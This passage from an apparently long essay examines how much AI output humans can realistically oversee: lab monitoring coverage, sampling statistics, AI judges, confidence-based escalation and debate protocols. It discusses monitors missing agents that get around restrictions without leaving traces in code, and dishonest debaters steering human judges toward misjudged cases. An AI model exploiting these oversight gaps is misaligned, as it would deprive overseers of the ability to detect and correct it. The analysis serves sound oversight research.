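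The 50 cases a week are also not evidence that attention is scarce. At the rate assumed in the running example, one person could make 50 careful judgments in a day. Long transcripts take longer, but even at three hours each, 50 would occupy only about four people full-time. Anthropic could presumably find more people if it thought the next cases on the list were worth reading. The company may have few reviewers, each case may take days, or the automated review may leave only about 50 cases a week that look serious. The published numbers fit all three explanations, which have very different implications for the hierarchy. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts in a week, however, would take 400 people, even at 50 a day each.

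### What social media platforms must disclose

Large social media platforms used both software and people to moderate content long before language models could do it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to disclose more about their moderation than AI laboratories disclose about their agents. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must tell the user why and whether it used automation to decide. The largest platforms must also report how many people they employ to moderate content in each official EU language, and all but the smallest must publish indicators of how accurate their automated systems are.

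Even these disclosures don't measure coverage in the sense used here, because the explanations concern only posts that a platform restricted. Most posts stay up, so the share of restrictions that a person decided is a poor guide to the share of posts that a person checked. A platform could have people confirm every removal and still show them almost none of the harmful posts that its software missed.

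### Where people still check much of the work

Some surveys seem to show that people still see a large share of the judgments, in contrast to the tiny shares at the laboratories. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners and interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents in banks, hospitals, technology companies and elsewhere. They report that 74 percent of the deployed systems depend primarily on human evaluation, and that in 68 percent the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

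The 74 percent comes from only 31 answers, so it represents about 23 systems. Respondents could also choose several methods, so the question doesn't support the word "primarily". About half of the systems used an AI judge, and 39 percent combined one with human checks.

The larger difficulty is that the survey counted systems rather than outputs. Suppose one company has people check all 100 of its agent's outputs, while another has them check 100 out of a million. Then 100 percent of systems use human evaluation, but people have seen only 0.02 percent of the outputs. The interviews describe arrangements like the second company's. In all the teams that used AI judges, the judge rated its confidence in each response, experts reviewed the low-confidence cases, and people checked a random sample of the others. Pan and colleagues don't report how large these samples were.

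Still, I think the survey is informative about the period it covers, April to November 2025. Over 90 percent of the deployed systems served people rather than other software, and about half served the company's own employees. An engineer who asks an agent why a server failed reads the answer and decides what to do. Each user is also a reviewer, so human attention grows with the number of outputs. It stops keeping pace when agents start to work for other agents, or when each employee starts 20 tasks at a time.

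In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask how much human review an AI system needs. They tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the system reads a patient's record, decides whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states how confident it is. An oversight policy determines which audits the hospital accepts automatically and which go to a clinician. The researchers look for the cheapest policy that reaches a required reliability, then test it on cases they didn't use to choose it.

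Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, with 72.8 and 72.5 percent of the audits right. To reach 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6 percent. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to which audits it had got wrong.

These shares are enormous next to the laboratories' figures, and they buy an improvement of just over three percentage points. They depend heavily on how often the clinician is right, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed rather than measured. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. If a random selection of cases goes to people, the share they must review is

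(target − agent's accuracy) / (reviewer's accuracy − agent's accuracy)

If an agent is right 72.8 percent of the time and the target is 76 percent, reviewers who never make a mistake have to see 12 percent of the cases. Reviewers who are right 90 percent of the time have to see 19 percent, and those who are right 80 percent of the time have to see 44 percent. Raising the target to 80 percent increases the share for the 90-percent reviewers from 19 to 42 percent. The formula leaves out the choice of cases by confidence and the safety margin for chance, so it doesn't reproduce the published shares. But it shows that human review of a small share of cases can correct an agent's work only if the agent rarely fails or something else finds the failures.

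### Why the shares differ so much

| What people saw | Out of | Share | Period | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on an agent's behavior | All its interactions in training | Under 1% | 2017 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Pull requests with any human review | All pull requests at one company | 68% | By April 2026 | He and colleagues, from company records |
| Pull requests with a human comment | The same | 21% | By April 2026 | The same |
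| Pull requests with a formal human review | Those by fleet operators in public AI projects | Under 30% | After early 2024 | *Comprehension Audits* |
| About 1,000 conversations | Tens of millions from internal coding agents | 0.001–0.01% | Published March 2026 | OpenAI |
| About 50 cases a week | About 100,000 flagged transcripts a week | 0.05% | August 2026 | Anthropic, according to Mint |
| Systems that use human evaluation | 31 deployed systems | 74% | 2025 | Pan and colleagues, from a survey |
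| Clinical audits that people would have to review | All audits in a test | 29.6% and 39.2% | Published 2026 | Chatrath and colleagues, with assumed reviewers |

Much of the spread in reported shares comes from the unit being counted. If an agent makes 500 decisions while writing a program, and an engineer reads and approves the single pull request that results, people have reviewed 100 percent of the pull requests, none of the transcripts and very few of the decisions. A laboratory could truthfully publish any of these figures. The pull request is a reasonable unit for someone who wants to know if the program works. But an agent that tried to get around a restriction may leave no trace of it in the finished code, in which case a reviewer would have to read the transcript to find out.

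How many cases people need to see also depends on the purpose of the review. Code review and clinical audits are supposed to catch ordinary mistakes, which are common, so people have to look at a lot of cases. The laboratories' monitors look for rare misbehavior, and it would make little sense for people to read millions of uneventful transcripts in full. A low share there could mean that the filter works well, or equally that it misses most of what matters. The escalated cases can't be used to tell which, because the filter selected them and they aren't a random sample.

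To work out coverage, an outsider would need the number of transcripts, the number that people opened, how the company chose them and how long people spent on each. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic supply some of this, but not the reviewers' hours or how many AI-cleared cases a person then checked. Anthropic did publish the share of its computing power for AI research and development that goes to safety work, which was about 6 percent in a sample week in July 2026, according to Mint. There is no such figure for people's time, although it is harder to increase than computing power.

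This could change fairly soon. Anthropic plans to publish its metrics regularly, and Ghaffary reports that it also plans to embed outside evaluators with access to internal systems and data comparable to employees' access. The evaluators could measure how many transcripts people open and how long they spend on them.

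## What can people infer from a small random sample of judgments?

The ten reviewers at the AI developer can check 500 of a million outputs a day. They will miss nearly every fault, but if they pick the 500 at random, they can estimate fairly well how many of the million are faulty.

Suppose they find faults in 50 of the 500, or 10 percent. A different 500 would have given a slightly different number. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95 percent margin, chosen so that in about 95 of 100 such samples the true rate lies within that distance of the estimate. For an error rate p and n reviews, the margin is roughly

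1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an observed rate of 10 percent in a random sample of 500 judgments, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7.4 and 12.6 percent.

The number of outputs doesn't appear in this formula. A more exact version multiplies the margin by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the number of outputs, but this matters only if people review a large share of the outputs.

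| Outputs | Share reviewed | 95% margin with 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 1.9 points |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 2.6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 2.6 points |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00005% | 2.6 points |

The developer's output could therefore grow a thousandfold, and the same ten people could still estimate its error rate about as precisely as before. Halving the margin of error, however, would take four times as many reviews.

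The developer has fewer reviews to rely on for each estimate if it wants to know more than one error rate. If the outputs come in equal numbers from 100 kinds of task, the daily sample contains about five of each, and five faultless outputs of one kind are compatible with an error rate of 45 percent. The employee at the chatbot company has the same problem, because the ten answers she reviews in a day, even if all are good, rule out only error rates above about 26 percent. After 30 days she would have 300 reviews and, at an error rate of 10 percent, a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points.

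Knowing the error rate doesn't correct the errors. If 10 percent of outputs are faulty, the developer's systems produce 100,000 faulty outputs a day, and the reviewers see about 50 of them.

### Rare errors

People can learn much less about rare errors from a sample of this size. If a share p of outputs is faulty, the chance that 500 random ones are all fine is (1 − p)^500. This is still about 5 percent when p is 0.6 percent, so a day of reviews without a fault can't rule out lower rates. In general, if n randomly chosen outputs are reviewed and none is faulty, people can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

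| Error rate to rule out | Faultless reviews needed | Days at 500 a day | Faulty outputs a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 500 | 1 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 300,000 | 600 | 10 |

Six hundred days is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewers find no faults. If they find one, they need about 474,000 reviews to support the same claim, which takes 949 days. They are also likely to find a fault unless the true rate is well below the one they want to rule out. The chance of finding no faults in 300,000 reviews is 5 percent if the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, and 74 percent if it is one in a million.

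Coverage, the share of outputs that people review, hardly affects the precision of an estimate, but it greatly affects how soon people notice a fault. If people review a random 0.05 percent of outputs, they see on average one of every 2,000 faulty outputs, however rare the fault is. If an agent starts to leak customer data in 100 outputs a day, random review at this rate will take 20 days on average to find the first case. To find it sooner, the developer needs more reviews or a better way of choosing cases, which the next section discusses.

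### Combining AI verdicts with human ones

The AI evaluators have meanwhile judged all million outputs. Their verdicts are worth using because they contain some information, even if they are often wrong. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) give a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. They designed it for scientific data, such as predicted protein structures, and built on older techniques from survey sampling.

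Suppose that the AI evaluators flag 8.6 percent of the million outputs as faulty. On the 500 outputs that people also reviewed, the verdicts compare as follows:

| | People found a fault | People found no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the output | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| AI passed the output | 15 | 445 | 460 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

On this sample, the AI flagged 8 percent of outputs and people found faults in 10 percent, so the AI's rate was two points too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this difference the rectifier. The AI flagged 8.6 percent of the full million outputs, and adding two points gives an estimated fault rate of 10.6 percent.

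The margin has one part for the rectifier and one for the AI's overall rate:

1.96 × √(variance of the disagreements / 500 + variance of the AI verdicts / 1,000,000)

The second part is negligible because there are so many AI verdicts. For the first, each output scores 1 if only the AI flagged it, −1 if only people did, and 0 if they agreed. Since 480 of the 500 scores are zero, their variance is 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the human verdicts. The combined estimate is 10.6 percent, plus or minus 1.7 points, whereas the human verdicts alone give 10 percent, plus or minus 2.6 points. Without the AI, people would have needed about 1,135 reviews to get the same margin.

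The corrected estimate is right on average even if the AI evaluators are badly biased, because people measure the bias directly. But a poor evaluator can make the estimate less precise than if people had ignored the AI. For example, if the AI had caught 25 of the 50 faults and wrongly flagged 25 good outputs, the margin of error would be 2.8 points. A later version called PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the AI verdicts less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, 500 reviews combined with that AI's verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 620 reviews alone would.

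### Tests with AI judges

Researchers have recently adapted these methods to language models that act as judges. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared prediction-powered inference with an older correction from medical testing, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. That estimator uses the share of faults that the judge catches (70 percent in the example) and the share of good outputs that it passes (98.9 percent):

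(0.086 + 0.989 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.989 − 1) = 10.9 percent

The answer is similar, but Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. It is less precise because its denominator approaches zero as the judge gets closer to guessing, which turns small errors in the measured rates into large errors in the result.

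Another test of the methods used about 1,400 human votes from Chatbot Arena, each comparing Claude Opus 4 with one of three other models. A random tenth of the votes was kept and the rest were hidden, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same pairs of answers. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected AI verdicts gave 90 percent confidence intervals that never contained the true win rate in 1,000 repetitions. Intervals from PPI++ contained it about as often as they should.

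Those intervals, however, were 27 to 30 points wide, too wide to tell which of two closely matched models people prefer. The judges were not very good at predicting the votes. Their error rates, measured on small samples, imply that they made each human vote worth about 1.25 votes in the best combination and 1.02 in the worst. This is partly because people often disagree about such comparisons.

How much a judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and people's, which is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the formula

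effective reviews = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

In the invented example, ρ² is 0.58, so with the best weight, 500 reviews are as informative as about 1,190 would be without the judge. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 multiplied the effective number of human labels by about 1.5, and one with a ρ² of 0.6 multiplied it by about 2.3. Arawjo advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2.

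The correction is necessary even when a judge agrees closely with people. When Arawjo simulated judges that rate work on a scale and used their uncorrected scores, false findings were most common at agreement scores of 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. A judge that consistently favors long answers by a small amount can still agree closely with people, and because its scores contain little noise, researchers using a statistical test can easily mistake that preference for a real difference in quality.

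If people and the AI agree on all 30 cases they both judged, the calculated margin of error almost disappears because the disagreements have no variance. Yet by the rule of three, 30 agreements are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 10 percent across all cases. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to the sample, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

A small random sample will usually miss rare errors. If 1 output in 100,000 is faulty, a random sample of 500 will contain no faulty outputs 99.5 percent of the time. In those cases, the reviewers learn nothing about how often the AI evaluators catch such faults.

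### The factor-of-two limit

In the worked example, the AI verdicts more than doubled the value of the human reviews. This was possible because the AI was right about 96 percent of the outputs, while only 90 percent of the outputs were correct. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's outputs are, ρ² can be at most 0.5. No unbiased method of combining the verdicts with human labels can then save more than half of those labels, even with unlimited AI verdicts. The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts on randomly sampled cases, and methods that use only the verdicts, not the content of the cases.

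If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a judge that passes every output without reading it is also right 90 percent of the time. A judge with 90 percent accuracy may therefore provide no information. The most useful judge with that accuracy would catch all 50 faults in the sample of 500 but wrongly flag another 50 outputs, so half of its flags would be wrong. With its help, 500 reviews would be as informative as 900 without it.

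A judge can be useless even at much higher accuracy. If a model is right 99 percent of the time and a judge flags a random 1 percent of its outputs, the judge's verdicts are correct for about 98 percent of all outputs. The share it flags also matches the model's error rate on average. But people can't know that the share matches without checking outputs themselves, and the judge's verdicts don't help them check because the flags are random.

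The limit affects the strongest models most because their developers have no better judge. Developers usually evaluate a new model with an older one or a copy of the new model. If judging an output is about as hard as producing it, such a judge will make at least as many mistakes as the model does. The required accuracy also rises as models improve. A judge that is right 95 percent of the time is accurate enough to evaluate a model that is right 90 percent of the time, but not one that is right 97 percent.

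Without human labels, a weak judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and 20 wrong. Model A answers the same 80 correctly plus five of the other 20, for a true score of 85. Model B answers the same 80 correctly plus 15 of the others, for a true score of 95. Marked against the judge's answers, A scores 95 and B scores 85, because a model loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong.

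Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. When the judge gave probabilities instead, the gain slightly exceeded two for one more model, which was about 5 percent less accurate than its judge. The proof doesn't depend on these particular models, all of which developers have long since replaced.

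The limit loosens when judging is easier than doing, as Leike and colleagues assumed for recursive reward modeling. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the mistakes that the model makes, prediction-powered inference can gain at most a factor of 2/ε. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could therefore make each human label worth up to 20. The judge seems more likely to have this advantage when it evaluates a program it can run and test than when it evaluates a forecast or a research plan.

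Adding more AI judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often this happens when judges decide whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges were worth about two independent ones, and the panel did no better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 was also worth about two independent votes on similar tasks.

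A standard formula for correlated votes explains why the number hardly moves. If any two judges' errors have a correlation r, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.44, nine judges are worth 2.0 independent ones and 32 are worth 2.2. An unlimited number would be worth 2.3.

For the developer with 500 reviews a day, a judge no better than the evaluated system can at most make those reviews as informative as 1,000. At an error rate of 10 percent, this would reduce the margin of error from 2.6 percentage points to 1.9. The proof doesn't guarantee the same gain for very rare errors, but if it held, ruling out an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300 days instead of 600.

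### Experts who can only rule answers out

The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers can always tell whether an output is correct, but for some questions no single person can. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness doesn't involve the heart without knowing what the illness is.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from experts' partial judgments. Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one expert's field. For every question, the evaluator picks one expert at random and asks only whether the answer in their field is right. If the expert says yes, the evaluator knows the right answer. If the expert says no, the evaluator knows one wrong answer and checks whether the AI system chose it.

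With four possible answers, three are wrong, and the expert has ruled out one of these at random. An AI system that answers wrongly therefore has a one in three chance of having chosen the answer that the expert ruled out. If this happens in 8 percent of cases, the system must be wrong in about 24 percent and right in 76 percent. In general, if q is the share of cases in which the system avoids the ruled-out answer,

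accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

which here is 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76.

A partial label contains less information than a full one. To match the precision of one full label, the evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A partial labels, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the system's accuracy. That is 3.6 in this example, but 71 with 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 20 percent. Yin and colleagues saw this loss of precision when they tested a model on assigning Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries. On the smaller version of the test, partial labels gave an accuracy estimate of 11 percent with a standard deviation of 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19 percent with a standard deviation of 7 points.

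Partial labels worked better on abstracts of medical papers, where there were fewer categories and the model was more accurate. Accuracy was 70.4 percent with ordinary labels, 68.8 percent with partial labels, and 69.7 percent with a combination, which had the smallest standard deviation of the three. Yin and colleagues also used partial labels to guide an automatic search for better arrangements of AI agents, and the resulting systems beat several designed by hand.

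The researchers simulated the experts in these experiments by deriving partial labels from answer keys, so every expert was always right about their own field. Real experts may be unsure, or their fields may overlap. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of possible answers, although Yin and colleagues suggest that some open problems fit this form. When a service fails, for example, each engineer may be able to say that the fault isn't in their component.

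Partitioned supervision lets people help judge work they otherwise couldn't, but it requires more judgments. In the four-answer example, 500 partial answers are worth about 140 ordinary reviews. Specialists might rule out their own field much faster than they could solve the whole problem, which would offset some of the extra work, but the experiments can't show whether they do.

### Selection, mistakes and change

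All these estimates require people to choose cases at random, so the transcripts that Anthropic's monitors select wouldn't qualify, and neither would the first ten emails of the morning. People can review some kinds of output more often than others if they know each case's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Most methods for AI judges also assume that earlier verdicts don't affect which cases people select, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes this assumption for rankings of models. Random selection also prevents evaluators from knowing in advance which of their verdicts people will check, which is a condition for Calvo and Wellisz's result about unannounced checks.

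The formulas also work only if the human verdicts are correct. If reviewers overlook a fifth of the faults, a true error rate of 10 percent looks like 8 percent. With 500 reviews, the margin of error is 2.4 points, so the estimated range still includes the true rate. Increasing the sample to 50,000 reviews narrows the margin to 0.24 points, and the developer becomes very confident that the rate is close to 8 percent when it is actually 10.

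Reviewers' mistakes are even more damaging when faulty outputs are rare. Reviewers who wrongly reject 1 good output in 1,000 would report about 300 faults in 300,000 faultless outputs. The developer would have to recheck every one of those reports before claiming a fault rate below 1 in 100,000. Reviewers may also make more mistakes as their workload grows, which a later section discusses.

Finally, the AI system has to behave the same way whether or not people are sampling it. Angelopoulos and colleagues first assume that the labeled and unlabeled cases come from the same source, then extend their method to certain known kinds of change. Chen and colleagues leave open what happens when people check a judge on one set of users or tasks and then use it on another.

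The developer therefore has to choose how many days of reviews to combine. If the error rate rises from 10 to 15 percent overnight, comparing one day's 500 reviews with the previous day's will usually reveal it, but a rise from 10 to 12 percent will usually look like chance. Combining several weeks of reviews would reveal the smaller rise, but only after it had lasted for some time. The system will probably change before the developer can rule out very rare errors. A developer that replaces its model every three months collects about 45,000 reviews of each version. Even if none of those reviews finds an error, the developer can only rule out error rates above about 1 in 15,000.

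## Can AI evaluators pick out the cases that people should see?

A random sample shows the people at the top how common faults are, but it contains very few of the faulty outputs. People could find more of them if the AI evaluators chose which cases to pass up for review. The escalation rate is the share of cases that the evaluators pass up. For the developer with a million outputs a day, it can be at most 0.05 percent, because the ten reviewers can check only 500 outputs a day between them.

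Suppose 100 of the million outputs are harmful, and the evaluators flag 95 percent of the harmful outputs and 0.04 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators flag the output | 95 | 400 | 495 |
| Evaluators pass the output | 5 | 999,500 | 999,505 |

The reviewers have just enough time for the 495 flagged outputs. If they recognize harm when they see it, they find 95 harmful outputs a day, compared with one every 20 days under random review.

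The other five are very hard to find. If the developer hired ten more people to check a random 500 of the outputs the evaluators passed each day, they would find one of the five about once every 400 days.

False alarms matter so much because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. An evaluator that flags 0.4 percent of harmless outputs would send people about 4,100 cases a day. They could open 500 of these, and if they chose at random they would find about 12 harmful outputs. With an evaluator that catches only 80 percent of harmful outputs but flags just 0.04 percent of harmless ones, they would find 80. If volume grew tenfold and the rates stayed the same, the evaluators would correctly flag 950 harmful outputs a day, which is more than people could review even without any false alarms.

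The developer also has to measure the detection rate, which it can't do from the flagged outputs alone. One way is to plant 100 outputs it knows are harmful. If the evaluators flag 95 of them, the true rate for such outputs is probably between 89 and 98 percent. The rate could be much lower for kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

AI agents often overlook signs of trouble in their own work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in only 31 percent of runs. The sample leaves out runs that succeeded because an agent caught its error in time, and an AI model annotated the runs. A dedicated evaluator might notice more than an agent that is busy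 with the task.

### Escalating when the evaluator is unsure

An evaluator can escalate the cases it is unsure about, as workers in Garicano's model take the problems they can't solve to an expert. This works only if the evaluator tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents an early method with a statistical guarantee.

Their AI judges compare two answers and predict which one people would prefer. A verdict counts only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold λ. The method sets λ so that, with high probability,

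P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the highest rate of disagreement that the user will accept. To find λ, the researchers take about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. They start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagreed with people above it. From this count they calculate a cautious upper estimate of the true disagreement rate. They then lower the threshold step by step for as long as this upper estimate stays below α.

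Language models tend to overstate their confidence. Jung and colleagues therefore showed each judge model a few examples of the choices made by each of five annotators, had it imitate each annotator, and used the agreement among the imitations as the model's confidence. On one set of chatbot answers, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy by more than half.

If a cheap AI judge has low confidence in its decision, the case goes to a stronger one. If the strongest judge also has low confidence, the case stays undecided. The researchers repeated each test 1,000 times with different calibration cases and aimed to meet the target in at least 90 percent of runs.

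| Task | Target agreement with people | Cases the AI judges decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The guarantee held, even when the calibration cases came from different chatbots than the test cases. But the judges left between 22 and 44 percent of cases undecided. If people had to decide these, the developer with a million outputs would need about 4,500 to 8,900 reviewers instead of ten. Today's models would probably leave fewer cases undecided than the 2023 and 2024 models in this test, but they would have to leave several hundred times fewer for ten reviewers to be enough.

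A more basic problem is that the guarantee concerns the average case. Suppose that the judges decide 557,000 of the million outputs and confidently pass all 100 harmful ones. Those are only about 0.02 percent of the decided cases, so a guarantee of 90 percent agreement still holds. More human labels would allow a stricter guarantee, but 500 labels can't guarantee a disagreement rate below 0.46 percent, even if the judge agrees with people on all of them.

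The undecided cases were also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected several human verdicts on each comparison. On average, 90 percent of annotators sided with the majority on the cases that the AI judges decided, but only 82 percent did on the others. Escalating low-confidence cases therefore tends to send people the cases on which a single person's verdict is less reliable.

### Which 500 cases deserve a review?

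When people can review only 500 cases, an evaluator's doubt is not a good enough reason to escalate. The developer wants to know how much damage a review would prevent on average, which is

chance that the output is harmful × damage if it is × chance that the reviewer would notice

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an email contains an error that would cost $10, and a 1 percent chance that a database command would destroy records worth $100,000. If the reviewer would notice either problem, reviewing the email prevents $5 of damage on average and reviewing the command prevents $1,000, even though the evaluator is much less sure about the email. The developer should rank all its outputs by the average damage that review would prevent, and send people the top 500. The cutoff for human review then depends on the other outputs that day.

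In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to coding agents that ask for permission to act. He credits the main ideas to DeCCaF, which assigns cases to reviewers while accounting for costs and workload limits, and FALCON, which accounts for reviewer fatigue. His own guard combines a language model with fixed rules. It gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those above a threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a needless escalation, 5 for allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 for allowing one that the guard should have blocked.

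With these penalties, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty on the 125 test actions. The guard could escalate every dangerous action only by also escalating nearly all the safe ones. This is partly because a 2 percent chance of a 50-point disaster is enough to justify a 1-point interruption. It is also because Turan chose mostly difficult cases and labeled two thirds of the actions as needing approval or blocking. An agent's ordinary work would contain far more obviously safe actions.

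Turan then simulated reviewers who become less reliable after a certain number of cases. When reviewers stayed fully reliable for 50 cases, the best escalation rate was 72 percent. At that rate, 22 percent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39 percent when the guard escalated everything. He assumed the reviewers' decline rather than measuring it, so the result shows only that extra escalations can let more dangerous actions through if people tire this way.

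These two studies and the clinical one by Chatrath and colleagues did not test how well real reviewers handle a queue of cases that an AI system has selected for them.

### Paying an opponent to find the mistake

An evaluator that is confidently wrong about an output will not escalate it, however the developer ranks its cases. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving a second AI system an incentive to point out such mistakes. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most true and useful things, and training rewards each system for winning this zero-sum game.

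In their example, a person asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person has heard four statements, but a full comparison would also cover beaches, prices and weather, with objections to each point and replies to each objection. If there were ten options for each statement, there would be a million possible sequences of six statements.

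One path through this tree can be enough because each debater picks its best reply. If Alice can answer Bob's strongest objection, she could also have answered the weaker ones, so the person doesn't need to hear them. Similarly, an amateur who doesn't understand the moves can tell which of two professional Go players is probably stronger from the score of one game between them.

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some very large number. The same method would work for the developer's million outputs. Suppose Alice claims that exactly 1,200 of them are faulty. She also has to say how many are in each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single output. A person checks that output carefully, and this one judgment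 settles Alice's claim about the whole million.

This would save a great deal of human review, but Bob has to know what a person would think of every output to tell which half contains the error. The person also has to be right about the one output that the debate ends on, and the debaters choose that output. A reviewer who misjudges one output in 1,000 would misjudge about 1,000 of the million, and a dishonest Bob could steer the debate toward any of them. In a random sample, the same error rate would shift the estimate only slightly.

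In theory, debate between perfect debaters can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge can make only quick checks. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Irving and colleagues call this result an analogy. They say that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question.

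"AI Safety via Debate" describes an experiment in which the judge was a simple program trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels. The program was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels of an image, and 88.9 percent of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the six pixels. The debaters could not lie about the pixels, which made the liar's task harder than it would be in an argument about a research plan.

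### How many human judgments does a debate need?

The original proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With real systems, a liar might win because refuting a lie takes more computation than is available. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited resources.

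In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, and Bob either accepts the work or names one step he thinks is wrong. A person checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. If Bob can find the comma, a person has to read only a few sentences of the contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgments stays constant as the work gets longer, provided a person with unlimited patience could have checked all of it.

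A second version allows for people who disagree with one another. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning. She leaves one out because of a flaw in its method, and predicts that 75 percent of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes this, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent.

The number of judgments then grows with K², where K measures how much the final answer can change when people's individual judgments change slightly. If K doesn't depend on the length of the work, neither does the number of judgments. Even with K = 1, though, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, which would take the developer's ten reviewers more than a century. The number is this large because the protocol tests Alice's prediction to within 1/600, a margin for which an ordinary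 poll would need about 350,000 answers. A version of the proof that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants, and a practical system could accept a wider margin. The theorem describes how the human effort grows and isn't suited to estimating reviewers' workloads.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave two serious problems open. The first is the obfuscated argument, in which Alice presents a very long argument that contains a mistake somewhere. Bob can tell that the conclusion is wrong, but finding the faulty step would take an impossible amount of work, so he has nothing to show the judge. The second problem is that people can be consistently wrong about some questions. The proof allows for random variation between raters, but not for a mistake that most of them share.

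A later theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), shows that the judge has to read about 20 bits of the debate when the input is a million bits long. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and 20 bits are just enough to single out one item in a million. Most of what the judge reads is Bob's directions to the alleged mistake, and checking it takes only three more bits. No protocol can do much better if every part of the input matters.

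The title's claim about time holds only if the disputed step is quick to check. The theorem counts bits rather than time, so a person might still need anywhere from a few seconds to a day to answer one yes-or-no question about a program's safety. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited ability, and the researchers list tests with real language models as future work.

### Debates in front of human judges

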